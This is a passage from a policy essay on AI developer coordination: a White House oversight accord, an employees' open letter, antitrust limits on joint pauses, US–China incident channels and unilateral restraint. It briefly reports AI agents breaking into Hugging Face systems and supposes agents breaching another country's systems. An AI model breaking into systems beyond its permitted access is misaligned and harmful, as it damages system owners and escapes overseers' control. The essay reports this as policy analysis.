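Finally, the estimate doesn't matter if the aim is to stop a model from causing an accident. When OpenAI took tools away from agents that had broken into Hugging Face, it made another break-in by those agents less likely, regardless of what other models could do.

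### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to an industry agreement so far. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

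The accord includes several of the strongest American developers, but none of the Chinese companies that publish powerful open-weight models signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to find out whether the auditor has seen a problem and the company has fixed it.

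The accord expects companies to fix the problems they find, but it sets no level of danger at which they must restrict access to a model. In the two-firm model, it adds no penalty. It could still help companies that would restrict access if they trusted each other, but only if they share what their auditors find.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, puts the number at 1,324.

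The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a pause. The letter's text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that society "may need the option to buy time".

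The letter binds nobody, but it is useful evidence about the two-firm model. Its signatories work at these companies and say that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. That makes the letter less independent, but it also means a main competitor was willing to support joint restraint publicly.

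### Competition law and joint pauses

Companies that agreed with each other to slow down might break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

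An agreement to slow down could count as a restriction of output, which is illegal per se if its only purpose is to limit production. The legal risk depends heavily on the agreement's wording and structure. If three developers agree to wait 90 days before training their next models, a court may see competitors limiting what they produce. If they share safety research and each sets its own schedule, they are much safer legally. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which one developer's failed test leads the others to halt related work, is closer to the first example.

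An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposals on 12 September, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their main difficulty will probably be proving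 an agreement, because a company can publicly support a rival's essay without promising to follow it.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. Amodei has called for a narrow waiver for safety work, but lawmakers and smaller companies fear that even this waiver could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

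This suspicion is reasonable, because both firms in the model gain when they restrict access together, and their scores could be the same whether the gain came from greater safety or higher prices.

Officials also doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any developer with concerns. The department can review a planned collaboration in advance, but its approval would not stop customers from suing. A 2014 policy statement also lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably use it as a model for sharing jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle whether they can coordinate release dates.

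Lawyers disagree about how legally risky a joint slowdown would be. According to Clubic, John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have hurt themselves by talking about slowing down instead of about shared safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that the law protects them.

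Competition law can also support safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions more than the law required. AI developers that agreed to keep their safeguards at the legal minimum could face a similar case.

A statute requiring every developer to restrict its models would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. Officials would also decide when the restriction ended, so companies would find it harder to use the restriction to protect their profits.

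### The US–China dialogue

A US statute would not cover most Chinese developers, so a wider restriction would need China's cooperation. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

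US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has promised to restrict a model.

Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The US has no such national requirement yet, although California does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

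Earlier talks between the US and China give some reason for caution. When they met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But that November, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

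US export controls on chips could again conflict with efforts to cooperate with China on safety. Amodei wants the US to do both, and Congress is about to tighten the controls. They may slow Chinese developers, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint restriction isn't another attempt to hold it back.

The channel could still be useful before any treaty exists. If one country's agents broke into the other's systems, a quick warning might help the victim respond and keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular reports might also build some of the trust the two governments would need for a joint restriction.

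### The case for acting alone

A company can restrict its own models without a treaty, a new law or an exemption from competition law. This directly reduces the risk of an accident with those models, even if no competitor does the same. Acting alone helps much less against misuse, because attackers can switch to another model.

Amodei argues that one company's example can also change its competitors' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

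The events of September fit this account. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and 17 days later the White House accord called for an external auditor or evaluator at every signatory. But the Hugging Face breach had already put pressure on the whole industry, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

Cheap practices probably spread more easily than expensive ones. Hiring an evaluator costs very little compared with Anthropic's revenue, while delaying a new model for six months could drive away many customers. Attracting recruits and good publicity may be enough to persuade a competitor to hire evaluators, but not to delay a model. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November will be a better test of its influence than its use of evaluators was.

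Amodei also admits that his strategy has a drawback. A leading company's example has more influence, but a company that tries to stay in the lead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic restricted its models for long enough to fall behind, it would lose some of the influence that was supposed to make the restriction worthwhile.

Voluntary restraint could also weaken the case for a law. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and each voluntary pause makes self-policing look more workable.
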